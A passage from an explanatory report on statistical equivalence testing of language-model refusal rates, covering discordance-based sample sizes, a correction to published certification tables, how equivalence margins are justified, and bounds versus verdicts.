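The formula requires a discordance rate, which nobody knows before running both models. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for comparing medical tests that also work for refusals. The discordance rate cannot be lower than the difference between the two overall rates. As an upper limit, the paper uses the rate that would arise if the two sets of results were unrelated. For two models that each refuse 95% of harmful prompts, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 9.5%. A developer who plans for the upper limit needs about 8,100 prompts for a margin of ±1 percentage point, 900 for ±3 and 330 for ±5.

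A pilot run usually gives a better figure. The developer could run both models on a few hundred prompts and count how many results change, without looking at their direction. That count is enough to set the final number of prompts, and it doesn't show whether the new model will pass.

The pilot has to use the same mix of prompts as the main test. In Kadadekar's tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller cache changed 6 of 100 results on direct harmful requests but 32 of 120 on jailbreaks that put many examples before the request. At those rates, a test with a margin of ±3 percentage points needs about 570 prompts for direct requests and 2,500 for jailbreaks. A pilot of only direct requests would have badly underestimated the number of prompts needed to test jailbreaks.

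### Singh's certification tables

Singh collected discordance rates on a much larger scale, from 1,707 paired comparisons in public evaluation records. Each comparison is between a compressed model and its original on one task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Singh took the median discordance rate for each benchmark and tabulated how many questions an evaluation needs for margins of 1, 2 and 3 points, assuming a true difference of zero.

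The best-supported row, with 1,311 comparisons, is for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. At its median discordance rate of 14.0%, the table lists a requirement of 8,656 questions for a margin of ±1 percentage point, 2,164 for ±2 and 962 for ±3. Discordance varies between comparisons, so the requirement for ±3 is 637 questions at the 25th percentile of discordance and 1,780 at the 75th.

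Harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more questions. Models score lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on MMLU, but GPQA needs only about a third as many questions because compression changes fewer of its results. Singh concludes that an evaluator has to measure discordance rather than guess the sample size from how hard the questions seem.

Singh also compares these figures with what an evaluator would need if they treated the two runs as unrelated samples. Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark, and by 4.2 over all the comparisons together. For Llama-3.2-1B's safety results, with a starting safety rate of 64%, an unpaired test at ±1 would need about 39,000 prompts instead of 5,500.

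### A correction to the tables

Singh's sample sizes are too small for the 80% power they are meant to provide. The formula has the same form as the one above but uses 6.18, the square of 1.6449 + 0.8416, in place of 8.56. The method appendix correctly derives 1.6449 from the 5% level of each one-sided test. The error is in using 0.8416, the point that leaves 20% of a normal distribution on one side.

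Singh assumes a true difference of zero, so the observed change is equally likely to be too far up or too far down to pass. If 20% of samples fail on each side, the power is 60%. A 20% chance of failure on one side would give 80% power only if the observed change could fail in just one direction. That is nearly true when the true change is well away from zero, because the far bound then hardly matters.

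The correction multiplies every count by about 1.39. Each cell in this table gives Singh's number first, then the approximate number needed for 80% power. MuSR is a set of multi-step reasoning problems.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 8,656 / 12,000 | 2,164 / 3,000 | 962 / 1,330 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 2,993 / 4,150 | 749 / 1,040 | 333 / 460 |
| MuSR | 3.4% | 2,076 / 2,880 | 519 / 720 | 231 / 320 |
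| All comparisons | 12.0% | 7,420 / 10,300 | 1,855 / 2,570 | 825 / 1,140 |

The correction also means that showing equivalence takes more questions than detecting a difference as large as the margin, contrary to a side remark of Singh's. An ordinary two-sided test needs about 7.85 × d/m² questions to detect such a difference with 80% power, which is more than the uncorrected equivalence figure of 6.18 × d/m² but less than the corrected 8.56 × d/m².

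The error raises the paired and unpaired counts in the same proportion, so it does not change the factors by which pairing reduces the count. It also does not affect Singh's advice on using the tables. The tables cover accuracy, and Singh warns against applying them to benchmarks they don't include. A developer testing refusals should therefore use the formula with a discordance rate measured on refusal prompts. Reaching the required sample size gives the test a fair chance of showing equivalence, but does not guarantee that the model will pass.

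Most of the public evaluations Singh collected are too small to give a clear result at a margin of ±2 percentage points. In 1,398 comparisons of older models that volunteers had compressed, 4.9% passed an equivalence test at ±2 and 26.5% showed a statistically significant difference. In 309 comparisons of newer models from one vendor, 17.2% passed and 6.1% showed a significant difference. Neither result occurred in 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones. The newer compression methods change far fewer answers, but the evaluations still rarely contain enough questions to show that the remaining change is small.

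### A recipe that cannot pass at ±1

Kadadekar's report ends with a procedure for operators who want to turn on the 8-bit cache. They should run 1,000 of their own prompts with each cache setting, calculate the net change with a 95% confidence interval, and compare the interval with a margin of ±3 percentage points for chat products or ±1 for safety-critical ones.

At the discordance rates in Kadadekar's own study, no model change tested with this procedure could pass at ±1. With 1,000 prompts and a discordance rate of 6.4%, the smallest margin at which a change could pass is 1.3 points with the usual 90% interval and 1.6 points with the 95% interval that the procedure specifies. Passing at ±1 would require a discordance rate below 3.7%, or below 2.6% with the 95% interval, but the three models' rates on safety ranged from 6.2% to 15.4%.

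At ±3 the recipe works much better. With the usual interval and a true change of zero, 1,000 prompts give about 97% power at Llama-3.2-1B's discordance rate, but only 56% at Qwen's. The recipe could also work at ±1 for a change that alters very few answers. The safety discordance rate in the batch-size experiments was 0.6%, and 1,000 prompts would be more than enough at that rate.

The flaw leads to the cautious choice, because an operator who cannot show equivalence should keep the 16-bit cache, which Kadadekar recommends for safety-critical uses anyway. But a test that always fails gives the operator no information about the cache, and it may tempt someone under pressure to switch to a looser margin.

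A proper test at ±1 needs 5,500 harmful prompts that are different enough from one another to count as separate evidence, and finding them is harder than running them. Running them with both cache settings would take 11,000 answers. Kadadekar collected about 24,000 in roughly 14 hours on a single laptop, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Kadadekar reports 80% power for every comparison, but this is power to detect a difference of 3.4 to 8.4 points, depending on the comparison. An equivalence claim needs power to show that the difference is smaller than the margin. A study can be likely to detect an 8-point fall and still have no chance of showing that a change is smaller than 1 point. Kadadekar's advice to use at least 400 conversations for multi-turn chat rests on the same power analysis. In the conversation test on Llama-3.2-1B, 6 of 100 results changed. At that rate,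 400 conversations would give about 58% power at ±3 points and none at ±1.

### Zero passes in 160 tests

Running too small a test does more harm when someone takes a failure to show equivalence as proof of a difference. Banterhearts' *Multi-Turn Jailbreak Susceptibility Under Quantization* (2026), from the same project as the attention-cache study, tested four models, each compressed to six levels, against eight kinds of attack, seven of which spread the request over several turns of conversation. It used 50 harmful requests for each combination of model, compression level and attack, and measured the share of attacks that succeeded.

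None of the study's 160 equivalence tests between compression levels passed at ±3 points. In its summary of checks, Banterhearts marks this result as a success that "confirms non-interchangeability". It cites the same count in its conclusions to support the claim that neighbouring compression levels are not interchangeable.

With 50 requests, no result could have properly established equivalence at ±3. If one request changes outcome, the net change is 2 points and the standard error is also about 2, so the smallest passing margin is 5.3. If two requests change in opposite directions, the net change is zero, but the smallest passing margin is 4.7. If no request changes, the standard error is zero, which is as misleading as it was for the 100 identical conversations in the attention-cache study, because 50 unchanged results are compatible with a true discordance rate of up to 5.8%. An evaluator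 would need about 100 requests with no changes to rule out a rate of 3%.

Some of the 160 comparisons that did not pass apparently produced identical results. Two of the attacks on Llama-3.2-3B seem to have had a 0% success rate at all six compression levels. Under Banterhearts' reading, even these identical results confirm that the compression levels differ.

Other combinations do differ by far more than 3 points. One attack on Llama-3.2-1B never succeeded at the lightest compression and succeeded 86% of the time at the heaviest. The interval for that difference lies far outside the margin, which supports a verdict of real difference. The count of 0 in 160 does not distinguish cases like this one from those with too little data to tell. In the study's power analysis, the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting was typically about 15 points, and 27 in the least sensitive combinations.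 If an interval lies only partly outside ±3, the correct verdict is inconclusive.

Equivalence tests in other fields can also have no chance of passing. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports simulations in which the true correlation was zero, yet two standard tests had zero power to show that it lay within ±0.1 when samples had 200 observations or fewer.

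Banterhearts gives the correct interpretation elsewhere in the report. It cautions in the limitations section that 0 passes in 160 does not mean every neighbouring pair differs by a practically large amount, and it explains in the glossary that a failed test does not establish a difference, though one is possible. Its warning against assuming that compressed versions are interchangeable is still sound, since nobody has shown that they are. The large differences in particular models and attacks support that warning much better than the 160 failed tests do.

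## How is a margin chosen, and can it be chosen after the results?

An equivalence margin is the largest change in a model's behaviour that evaluators consider tolerable, so it cannot be calculated from test results, which show only how much the behaviour changed. Evaluators have justified margins by the decision at stake, by comparison with a known large effect, by convention, by the size of the test and by the random variation of an unchanged model. None of these grounds establishes 1, 3 or 5 points as the right margin for refusals, though some rule out particular values. An evaluator can choose a margin after the results only if the results do not influence the choice, which is hard to show in a field without accepted standards.

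### The smallest difference that would change a decision

The most direct way to justify a margin is to derive it from the requirement for release. Suppose a company requires its models to refuse at least 93% of a set of harmful prompts, and the current version refuses 95%. The company can then accept a fall of up to two points, and anyone who disputes that margin has to dispute the 93% requirement.

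Gringras justifies the ±2-point margin in the scaffold study in a similar but looser way, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. It is also smaller than the spread between the tested models on every benchmark. To make such a judgement easier, Gringras recommends converting the difference into the number needed to harm, which is the average number of cases per additional unsafe response. A fall of 1 point means one more unsafe response in every 100 cases, 3 points means one in 33, and 5 points means one in 20.

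Gringras's reason does not link the margin to a decision, so a reader cannot tell what a developer would do differently after a fall of 2.5 points than after one of 1.5. The main tests also applied the margin to an average of four benchmarks, although Gringras concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on such a single composite score. The composite's estimated reliability was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The reason fits the results for individual benchmarks better, which Gringras also reported at ±2 points.

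### A fraction of a known large effect

An evaluator who has no decision rule can compare the margin with a difference that everyone agrees is large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models with similar scores. Two other models had outscored these eight by 30 to 48 points, depending on the subject, and the paper argues that a difference about a tenth as large would hardly matter to someone choosing a model.

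Five points is about a tenth of 48 but a sixth of 30. The range also leaves out the paper's 19.2-point gap for specialist knowledge, and five points is more than a quarter of that. More seriously, the paper calls the margin pre-specified but justifies it with a gap calculated from the same ratings as the equivalence tests.

Basing the margin on an effect measured in other research avoids this circularity. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that compressing the attention cache made Mistral-7B lose 15.2% of its refusals, while a standard measure of text quality hardly changed. A margin set at a tenth of that loss would be about 1.5%. But the evaluator still has to choose which large effect to use. The severe losses from 4-bit compression described earlier ranged from 12 to 68 points, so the margin could be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.8 points, with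 larger losses giving looser margins. The choice of a tenth is also arbitrary.

### A margin as large as an effect that counts

However a margin is chosen, it should be smaller than any effect the same researchers would treat as real. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) broke this rule. The paper studied why language models become less accurate on puzzles that require tracking an exact state through more steps. It argued that if the models merely tended to reason at the wrong length, training on examples of the right length should raise accuracy by at least 5 points. The paper's own explanation, a limit in the models' architecture, predicted a gain of less than 3 points. The observed gain was 0.9 points.

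A gain of 5 points would therefore have counted as evidence for the rival explanation. But Guo and colleagues also used 5 points as the equivalence margin, so a gain of 4.9 points would have counted as no gain.

The paper reports an equivalence result only for a related experiment, in which a prompt encouraged the models to reason at greater length. The rival explanation predicted a gain of more than 10 points, and the paper's own explanation predicted a gain of less than 2. The gains were between 0.6 and 1.2 points, and the paper reports equivalence within ±5. Equivalence at that margin rules out a gain of more than 10 points but does not establish one of less than 2. For GPT-4o, treating the three runs in each condition as separate samples gives a 90% interval of about −2.2 to +3.8 points, which passes at ±5 but fails at ±2. In another condition, telling the models how many steps the solution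 needed raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points, which the paper describes as an improvement. With enough data, the 3.6-point gain would also pass the ±5 test as equivalent to no change.

### House convention

The attention-cache study uses ±3 points by convention. *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6*, from the same project, describes ±3 as the shared margin for its whole series of safety reports. A shared margin lets readers compare studies and gives them little reason to suspect that an evaluator chose it to fit one set of results.

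A margin adopted by convention is only as well justified as the original choice of that margin. Kadadekar argues that operators don't need the smaller cache to behave identically, only closely enough that the gain in speed outweighs any remaining loss of safety. This is a good argument for having a margin, but it doesn't explain why the margin should be 3 percentage points. If the margin depends on weighing speed against harm, a larger gain in speed would justify a wider one. Kadadekar also describes the margin as calibrated to one generation of graphics chips, although the amount of harm that users can tolerate doesn't depend on the chip.

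Statisticians have had the same difficulty for decades. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) starts from the premise that practitioners can rarely justify a margin objectively. Many quantities have no natural point at which a negligible change becomes a substantial one. In a shorter article for a general audience, Koobs and Koning add that no expert or convention can create such a point.

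### What the test can resolve

Evaluators sometimes choose a margin based on how many prompts they have. One of Singh's experiments compared two methods of 4-bit compression on 1,000 mathematics problems, and the two compressed models differed on 17.7% of them. At that discordance rate, 1,000 problems give 80% power to show equivalence within about ±3.9 points if the true difference is zero. The margin would be about ±7.8 points with 250 problems and ±1.2 points with 10,000.

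This calculation is a useful check on a margin chosen for other reasons. If it is used to set the margin, the developer who tests least benefits, because fewer prompts lead to a wider margin that is just as easy to pass. Singh has the evaluator declare the margin first, then works out how much testing it requires.

### The variation of an unchanged model

A model's answers can change even when nobody alters the model, and this variation might set a lower limit on the margin. If restarting the server changes the refusal rate by half a percentage point, it makes little sense to require a compressed model to stay within a quarter of a point.

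Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured such variation. They tested two models from the internet company Cloudflare that pick one answer from a fixed list, for example which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. Clef-flash has 9 billion parameters and Clef has 27 billion. Each model made the same 2,400 decisions under a range of conditions, and the authors counted how many decisions changed:

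| What changed between the two runs | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, uncompressed model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, uncompressed model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving software | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level routine for the same arithmetic | 10 | 14 |
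| Compression to 8 bits, two methods | 21 and 51 | 25 and 39 |
| Compression to 4 bits, two methods | 139 and 139 | 84 and 136 |

The largest change without any new compression was 22 decisions, or 0.92%. This is a discordance rate, which counts changes in both directions, whereas an equivalence margin limits the net change. The net change would have been 0.92 points if all 22 decisions had moved in the same direction, and typically about 0.2 points if each had been equally likely to go either way. Both figures are below 1 point, so noise of this size is not a reason to reject a margin of ±1.

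Refusals may be noisier than these multiple-choice decisions, because a small numerical difference early in a long answer can alter everything after it. The closest safety evidence is the batch-size experiment described earlier, in which 0.6% of the safety results changed. Multiple-choice decisions can also be noisier than the table shows. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, cited by Blagojevich and Sunderland, raising the number of simultaneous users from one to 64 changed up to 3.2% of the answers.

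If run-to-run noise doesn't consistently raise or lower the result, its net effect shrinks as the evaluator adds prompts, and with enough prompts almost any margin is achievable. Only a consistent shift would set a minimum margin that adding prompts couldn't reduce. A developer can check for such a shift by restarting the old model and running the planned equivalence test on it against itself. If that test fails, either the margin is too tight for the setup or the test has too few prompts.

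An evaluator can't tell from noise how much additional harm is acceptable either. If noise set the margin, a developer with unstable servers would get a wider margin than one with stable servers, which is the wrong incentive. For this reason, Blagojevich and Sunderland distinguish changes from compression, which are a tradeoff for saving memory, from changes between identical servers, which are a defect to fix. The amount of noise also depends on which runs an evaluator compares. With a third server for the 4-bit version of Clef, the count ranged from 4 to 22 depending on the pair.

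Developers should measure the noise before dismissing a change as within it. One form of 8-bit compression had been predicted to change no more decisions than a restart, but in Clef-flash it changed 2.1 points more (95% interval 1.5 to 2.7).

### How drug regulators set a margin

Drug regulators have a more systematic method for choosing margins in trials that compare a new drug with a standard treatment, often because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Most of these are non-inferiority trials, and a drug that is no better than a placebo could pass one if the margin is too wide.

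Regulators begin with earlier trials of the standard treatment against placebo. Suppose these showed that it prevents 10 heart attacks per 100 patients, with a 95% interval of 6 to 14. The cautious estimate is 6, the low end of the interval. A new drug that prevented 6 fewer heart attacks per 100 patients than the standard treatment might do nothing, so the margin can't be larger than 6 percentage points. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this figure M1 in its 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials.

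The next step is to decide how much of that effect patients may lose in return for other advantages, such as fewer side effects. If the new drug must keep at least half of it, the margin, which the FDA calls M2, is 3 points. Half is a common choice in trials of heart drugs. M1 comes from data, while choosing M2 takes medical judgement. This matches the international rules that Koobs and Koning quote, under which a margin needs "both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement". They add that the European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft rules keep the fixed margin as the standard approach.

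The method assumes that the standard treatment still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. Using it also does not prevent later criticism of a company's margin. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe two trials of ximelagatran, a drug intended to replace the blood thinner warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Both trials met a pre-specified margin of two percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. An FDA advisory committee then judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. When few patients have strokes to begin with, two points can be a large share of what the standard drug prevents.

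### What would be the placebo for a refusal rate?

The obvious baseline is the same model without safety training. Suppose that version refuses 5% of harmful prompts and the released one refuses 95%. Safety training then has an effect of 90 points, and the rule of keeping half of that effect would give a margin of 45 points. A changed model that refused only 51% of harmful prompts could pass, though no developer would call it equally safe.

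The method fails here because safety training has a far larger effect on how a model responds to direct harmful requests than most drugs have on disease. To arrive at a margin of ±3 points, the developer would have to require keeping about 97% of that effect, and for ±1 point about 99%. The comparison with the untrained model therefore hardly narrows the choice of margin, which depends almost entirely on a judgement about how much loss is tolerable.

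The comparison is more informative for prompts on which safety training has less effect. With the ordinary cache, Kadadekar's three models refused between 52% and 58% of jailbreaks that put many examples before the request. If versions without safety training refused 45% of them, the training would add only 7 to 13 points. If a model change had to preserve at least half of that gain, the margin could be only 3 to 7 points, depending on the model, and ±5 would be too wide for the weakest one.

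Language models have one advantage over drugs, which is that no ethical rule prevents a developer from running a version without safety training on the same prompts. Nobody then has to assume that an effect measured years ago still holds. If that version scores about as well as the released model, the prompts or the scoring can't detect a loss of safety, and passing at any margin means little. Outside evaluators can make this comparison only when the developer has released the version without safety training.

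A less demanding substitute for the placebo is the least safe model already available to customers, which resembles Gringras's comparison with the spread between models. Using this substitute would keep a changed model within the range of safety already on the market, but it would also mean that other models only had to match the least safe one.

### Sixteen claims without a margin

Most published claims of equivalence do not set a margin in advance, let alone justify one. Singh audited such claims in papers proposing compression methods, official descriptions of compressed models and the documentation of companies that supply serving software, following rules Singh had registered before starting. The audit found 17 claims, typically phrases such as "negligible degradation", and excluded one under those rules. None of the remaining 16 stated a margin in advance.

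Readers cannot easily run the missing test themselves. None of the 16 sources released the individual answers for the tasks behind its claim, although three released answers for other tasks. Five reported too little to be assessed numerically. To assess the other 11, Singh had to apply a single margin of ±2 points, which none of them had used.

The audit covers a small sample of claims about accuracy, and Singh does not extend the result to the whole literature. Claims that refusals are unchanged could be better or worse documented. But when any claim of no change is published with its results and without a margin, whoever proposes a margin later already knows which values the model would pass.

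### Why a margin chosen from the interval proves nothing

Campbell and Gustafson show that an equivalence test loses its 5% limit on false passes if the evaluator looks at the interval before setting the margin. In their extreme case, the evaluator sets the margin just beyond whichever end of the 90% interval is farther from zero. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 leads to a margin of ±0.51, and the test passes. Any other interval would also pass, so the result is not evidence of equivalence.

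A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make it wide enough to declare the models equivalent. If the interval for refusals is −2.2 to +0.2 points, a margin of ±2.5 is wide enough, and a margin of ±12 can produce the same verdict for a model that has plainly lost about ten points.

Less blatant ways of choosing a margin after the results also raise the error rate. Suppose a developer plans a margin of ±3 points but will switch to ±5 if the model fails. The true fall is 3 points, and the test has 1,000 prompts and a discordance rate of 5%. The model would pass about 5% of the time under the original plan and about 89% of the time with the fallback. In simulations, Campbell and Gustafson found that the error rate stays at 5% when the margin is independent of the data and rises steadily as the two become more closely tied.

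Whether a margin was chosen independently of the results matters more than when it was recorded. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, that failed to show the drug was better than an alternative. The company had set no non-inferiority margin, but an FDA reviewer accepted that the drug was non-inferior because insulin trials have a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points on a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the upper end of the trial's interval was 0.3. The standard could not have been chosen to fit this trial's results. Refusal tests have no standard margin, so recording one beforehand is the simplest way to show that the results did not influence it.

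In advice from 2001 that Campbell and Gustafson quote, European regulators allowed a company whose interval fits easily inside the planned margin to also claim the narrower limits that its data support. They did not allow companies to widen the margin after finding that the interval extends beyond it. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this could encourage companies to plan the widest margin they can and then tighten it.

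The statistician Tie-Hua Ng points out another drawback of claiming the tightest margin that passes: a second trial may not confirm the result. The narrowest passing margin is at the edge of what the data support, and as the series of tested margins becomes finer, the chance that an identical second trial would confirm the result falls towards one half. Testing a series of margins and reporting the narrowest one that passes does not raise the error rate, however, because a change that lies within ±2 points also lies within ±3.

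A developer can still name several margins in advance, as Gringras did, and report the verdict at each. Readers can then see how much the verdict depends on the margin, and the main verdict keeps its error guarantee.

### Reporting a bound instead of a verdict

Koobs and Koning propose that evaluators report the smallest passing margin, calculated in the previous section, instead of a verdict. Evaluators would treat this margin as an upper bound on the size of the true change. For Llama-3.2-1B's safety results with the 8-bit attention cache, the bound is 2.2 points.

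The guarantee concerns the bound. If μ is the true size of the change and Δ̂ is the reported bound, then

Pr(μ < Δ̂) ≥ 95%

so an evaluator who follows this procedure will report a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. Nobody has to choose a margin for this to hold, only the 5% error level.

Campbell and Gustafson showed that a margin taken from the interval always passes. That is compatible with this result, because reporting a bound on a change is different from claiming that the change is negligible. The developer whose model lost ten points can truthfully report that the change is smaller than 12 points, but would be wrong to call it negligible. Koobs and Koning accept that the usual error rate has no meaning for a margin taken from the data, but they argue that a procedure should be judged by how useful its guarantees are to decision makers.

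Those people can use the bound to estimate how much harm a release might do. They can calculate the harm that would result if the change in the model's behaviour were as large as the bound. If a larger change never does less harm, the true harm will be no greater than this estimate at least 95% of the time, even if they decide whether to release the model after seeing the bound. With a bound of 2.2 percentage points, for example, an operator can plan for up to 22 additional unsafe responses per 1,000 test prompts like those in the study.

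The evaluator still has to fix the 5% level in advance, because calculating bounds at many levels and then picking an attractive one loses the guarantee. Koobs and Koning use e-values so that the level can also be chosen after the results. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. An e-value of 20 against the hypothesis that the change is 3 points or more supports a bound of 3 points at the 5% level, and an e-value of 100 supports it at the 1% level.

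Calculating an e-value for every possible margin gives an equivalence curve. A reader can look at the whole curve before choosing a point on it. The guarantee is then that, across repeated studies, the ratio of the actual error rate to the stated one is at most 1 on average. A bound designed only for the 5% level will usually be tighter at that level, but evaluators can combine results by multiplying e-values from independent sets of prompts.

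### Exclusion bounds in practice

Some language model researchers already report bounds of the simpler kind. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a research team replaces the language model that scores its proposals with a newer version. To test whether differences in factual knowledge explain why the two versions disagree, they gave both the same facts. This narrowed the gap between the versions' scores by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.16.

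Zhang and Yang report that their equivalence test excludes effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more, rather than declaring that effect negligible. They call this figure, the observed effect plus 1.645 standard errors, an exclusion bound. Readers can compare it with any difference that matters to them. For example, the two versions in one family of models differed by about 0.31 standard deviations, so an effect below the bound would account for less than half of that gap.

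### What a release rule still needs

Someone still has to decide whether a bound of 2.2 points is acceptable for release. A manager who decides this after seeing the figure faces the same temptation as an evaluator who chooses a margin based on the interval. If the company instead decides in advance to release any model whose bound is below 3 points, it is using an equivalence test at ±3, because the two rules give the same answer for every set of results.

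Koobs and Koning agree that a test at a single margin is appropriate when the consequences depend only on which side of that margin the true change lies, as they might under a contract or regulation. They think this is rare elsewhere, because the margin would be easy to specify if a decision depended on a single value.

The bound is most useful when several people with different limits rely on the same test. Under Kadadekar's recommended limits, the operator of an ordinary chat product could accept Llama-3.2-1B's bound of 2.2 points, but the operator of a safety-critical system, who needs a bound below 1 point, could not. Neither has to accept the other's margin or repeat the experiment, but each has to fix a limit before reading the result.

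## Does a point mean the same at every refusal rate?

A 3-point fall in refusal rate matters more in a model that refuses almost every harmful prompt than in one that refuses little more than half of them. If a model answers 1% of harmful prompts, a 1-point fall doubles its harmful answers, a 3-point fall quadruples them, and a 5-point fall multiplies them by six. If it answers 40%, a 3-point fall increases them by only 7.5%. In general, if the old model answers a share h of harmful prompts, a fall equal to the margin m multiplies harmful answers by 1 + m/h.

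A developer who cares only about the number of extra harmful answers can defend a fixed margin, because three points means three more per 100 harmful prompts at any starting rate. But the developer usually wants to claim that the new model is as safe as the old one, and few people would say that if the rate of harmful answers had quadrupled from 1% to 4%.

### Starting rates in system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests as 97.84%. According to *Section 8*, this is 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 99.2%. Rates can be much lower on tests designed to break a model's safeguards. In the attention-cache study, Kadadekar found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 98% of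 direct harmful requests with the ordinary cache but only 57.5% of jailbreaks. The table shows how much a fall of each size would multiply the unsafe responses:

| Model and test | Unsafe responses now | Fall of 1 point | Fall of 3 points | Fall of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, harmful requests | 0.8% | ×2.3 | ×4.8 | ×7.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, harmful requests | 2.2% | ×1.5 | ×2.4 | ×3.3 |
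| Qwen2.5-1.5B, direct harmful requests | 2.0% | ×1.5 | ×2.5 | ×3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, jailbreaks | 42.5% | ×1.02 | ×1.07 | ×1.12 |

The two Claude models are separate models, but comparing them shows what each margin would allow if one replaced the other. A fall of 1.4 points fails at ±1 however many prompts the evaluator uses. Even if the evaluator treated the two runs as unrelated samples, the fall would pass at ±3 with about 300 prompts per model and at ±5 with fewer than 100. Yet the rate of unsafe responses nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

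Verbal descriptions can be ambiguous in the same way. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". If a model starts with nearly 99% safe responses, a one-point rise in unsafe responses can double their number.

A model's starting rate also depends on the setup. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it offers users, because most use happens there. A developer who wants to limit relative harm therefore has to measure the old and new models' rates in the same setup.

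### A model with almost no refusals to lose

At the other end of the scale, a model may refuse so rarely that a small change in points removes most of its refusals. In the batch-size experiments described earlier, only 9 of SmolLM2-1.7B's 2,340 safety results changed. By that rate, 0.38%, it was one of the two most stable of the seven core models. But Banterhearts Research Lab counted just 25 refusals by this model, so the 9 changes were equal to 36% of its refusal count, which made it the least stable of the seven by that measure. Phi-3.5-mini had the highest rate of change over all results, at 1.11%, but its changes were equal to only 2.25% of its refusal count.

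The lab is right to warn that the 0.38% may be low because there were few refusals to lose, but the 36% overstates the share of refusals that disappeared. Of the nine changes it counts, four went from refusal to compliance and five were new refusals, which cannot have come from the original 25.

The denominator is also unclear. The lab lists 1,356 refusals for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but each run had only 468 safety prompts, so the total must combine several batch sizes. If the same is true of SmolLM2, its 25 refusals are spread over six batch sizes, or about four per run. Five comparisons would then put about 20 refusals at risk, and losing four of them would be a loss of roughly one in five. Even this estimate is fragile, because the same prompt can change at several batch sizes. No batch size produced more than three changes, so as few as three prompts could account for all nine changes.

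A clearer figure would divide the refusals lost at each batch size by the refusals in the original run, and show both counts.

On that reading of the counts, SmolLM2 refused about 0.9% of the safety prompts. If it stopped refusing altogether, its refusal rate would fall by less than 1 point, so a pass at ±1 would be almost no evidence that it still refused those prompts.

### Converting a margin in points into a relative one

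Suppose a developer has justified a margin of 3 points for a model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts. That margin allows harmful answers to rise from 5% to 8%, a ratio of 1.6. The developer could use this ratio as the margin for other models. For a model that refuses 99%, it would allow harmful answers to rise from 1% to 1.6%, a margin of only 0.6 points. For a model that refuses 60%, it would allow a rise from 40% to 64%, and a margin of 24 points is unreasonably wide.

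The same change in percentage points gives an odds ratio closer to 1 in the middle of the scale. The odds of a harmful answer are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of refusals. In the example they rise from 5/95 (0.053) to 8/92 (0.087), an odds ratio of 1.65.

A third scale, Cohen's h, narrows more gently near 0% and 100%. For two rates p₁ and p₂ it is

h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|

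and the fall from 95% to 92% has an h of 0.12. The next table compares the four kinds of margin, all set to allow a rise of 3 points when the old model answers 5% of harmful prompts. Each entry is the largest rise in harmful answers, in points, that the margin allows.

| Harmful prompts answered by old model | Fixed margin | Ratio of 1.6 | Odds ratio of 1.65 | Cohen's h of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
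| 0.1% | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 24.0 | 12.4 | 6.1 |

When a model refuses almost every harmful prompt, the ratio and the odds ratio nearly agree. They differ most for a model that rarely refuses, like SmolLM2. A model that answers 99% of harmful prompts can stop refusing entirely and stay inside the ratio margin, because its harmful answers cannot grow by a factor of 1.6. The same model would exceed any odds-ratio margin, because the odds ratio becomes infinite when no refusals remain.

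No single scale in the table works well at every refusal rate. A developer could require the changed model to stay within both a percentage-point margin and an odds-ratio margin, for example ±3 points and an odds ratio between 1/1.65 and 1.65. The odds ratio would be the stricter limit for models that refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing, and the fixed margin would be stricter for the rest. Adding the second test does not raise the risk of a false pass, because the model has to pass both.

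### Cohen's h in use

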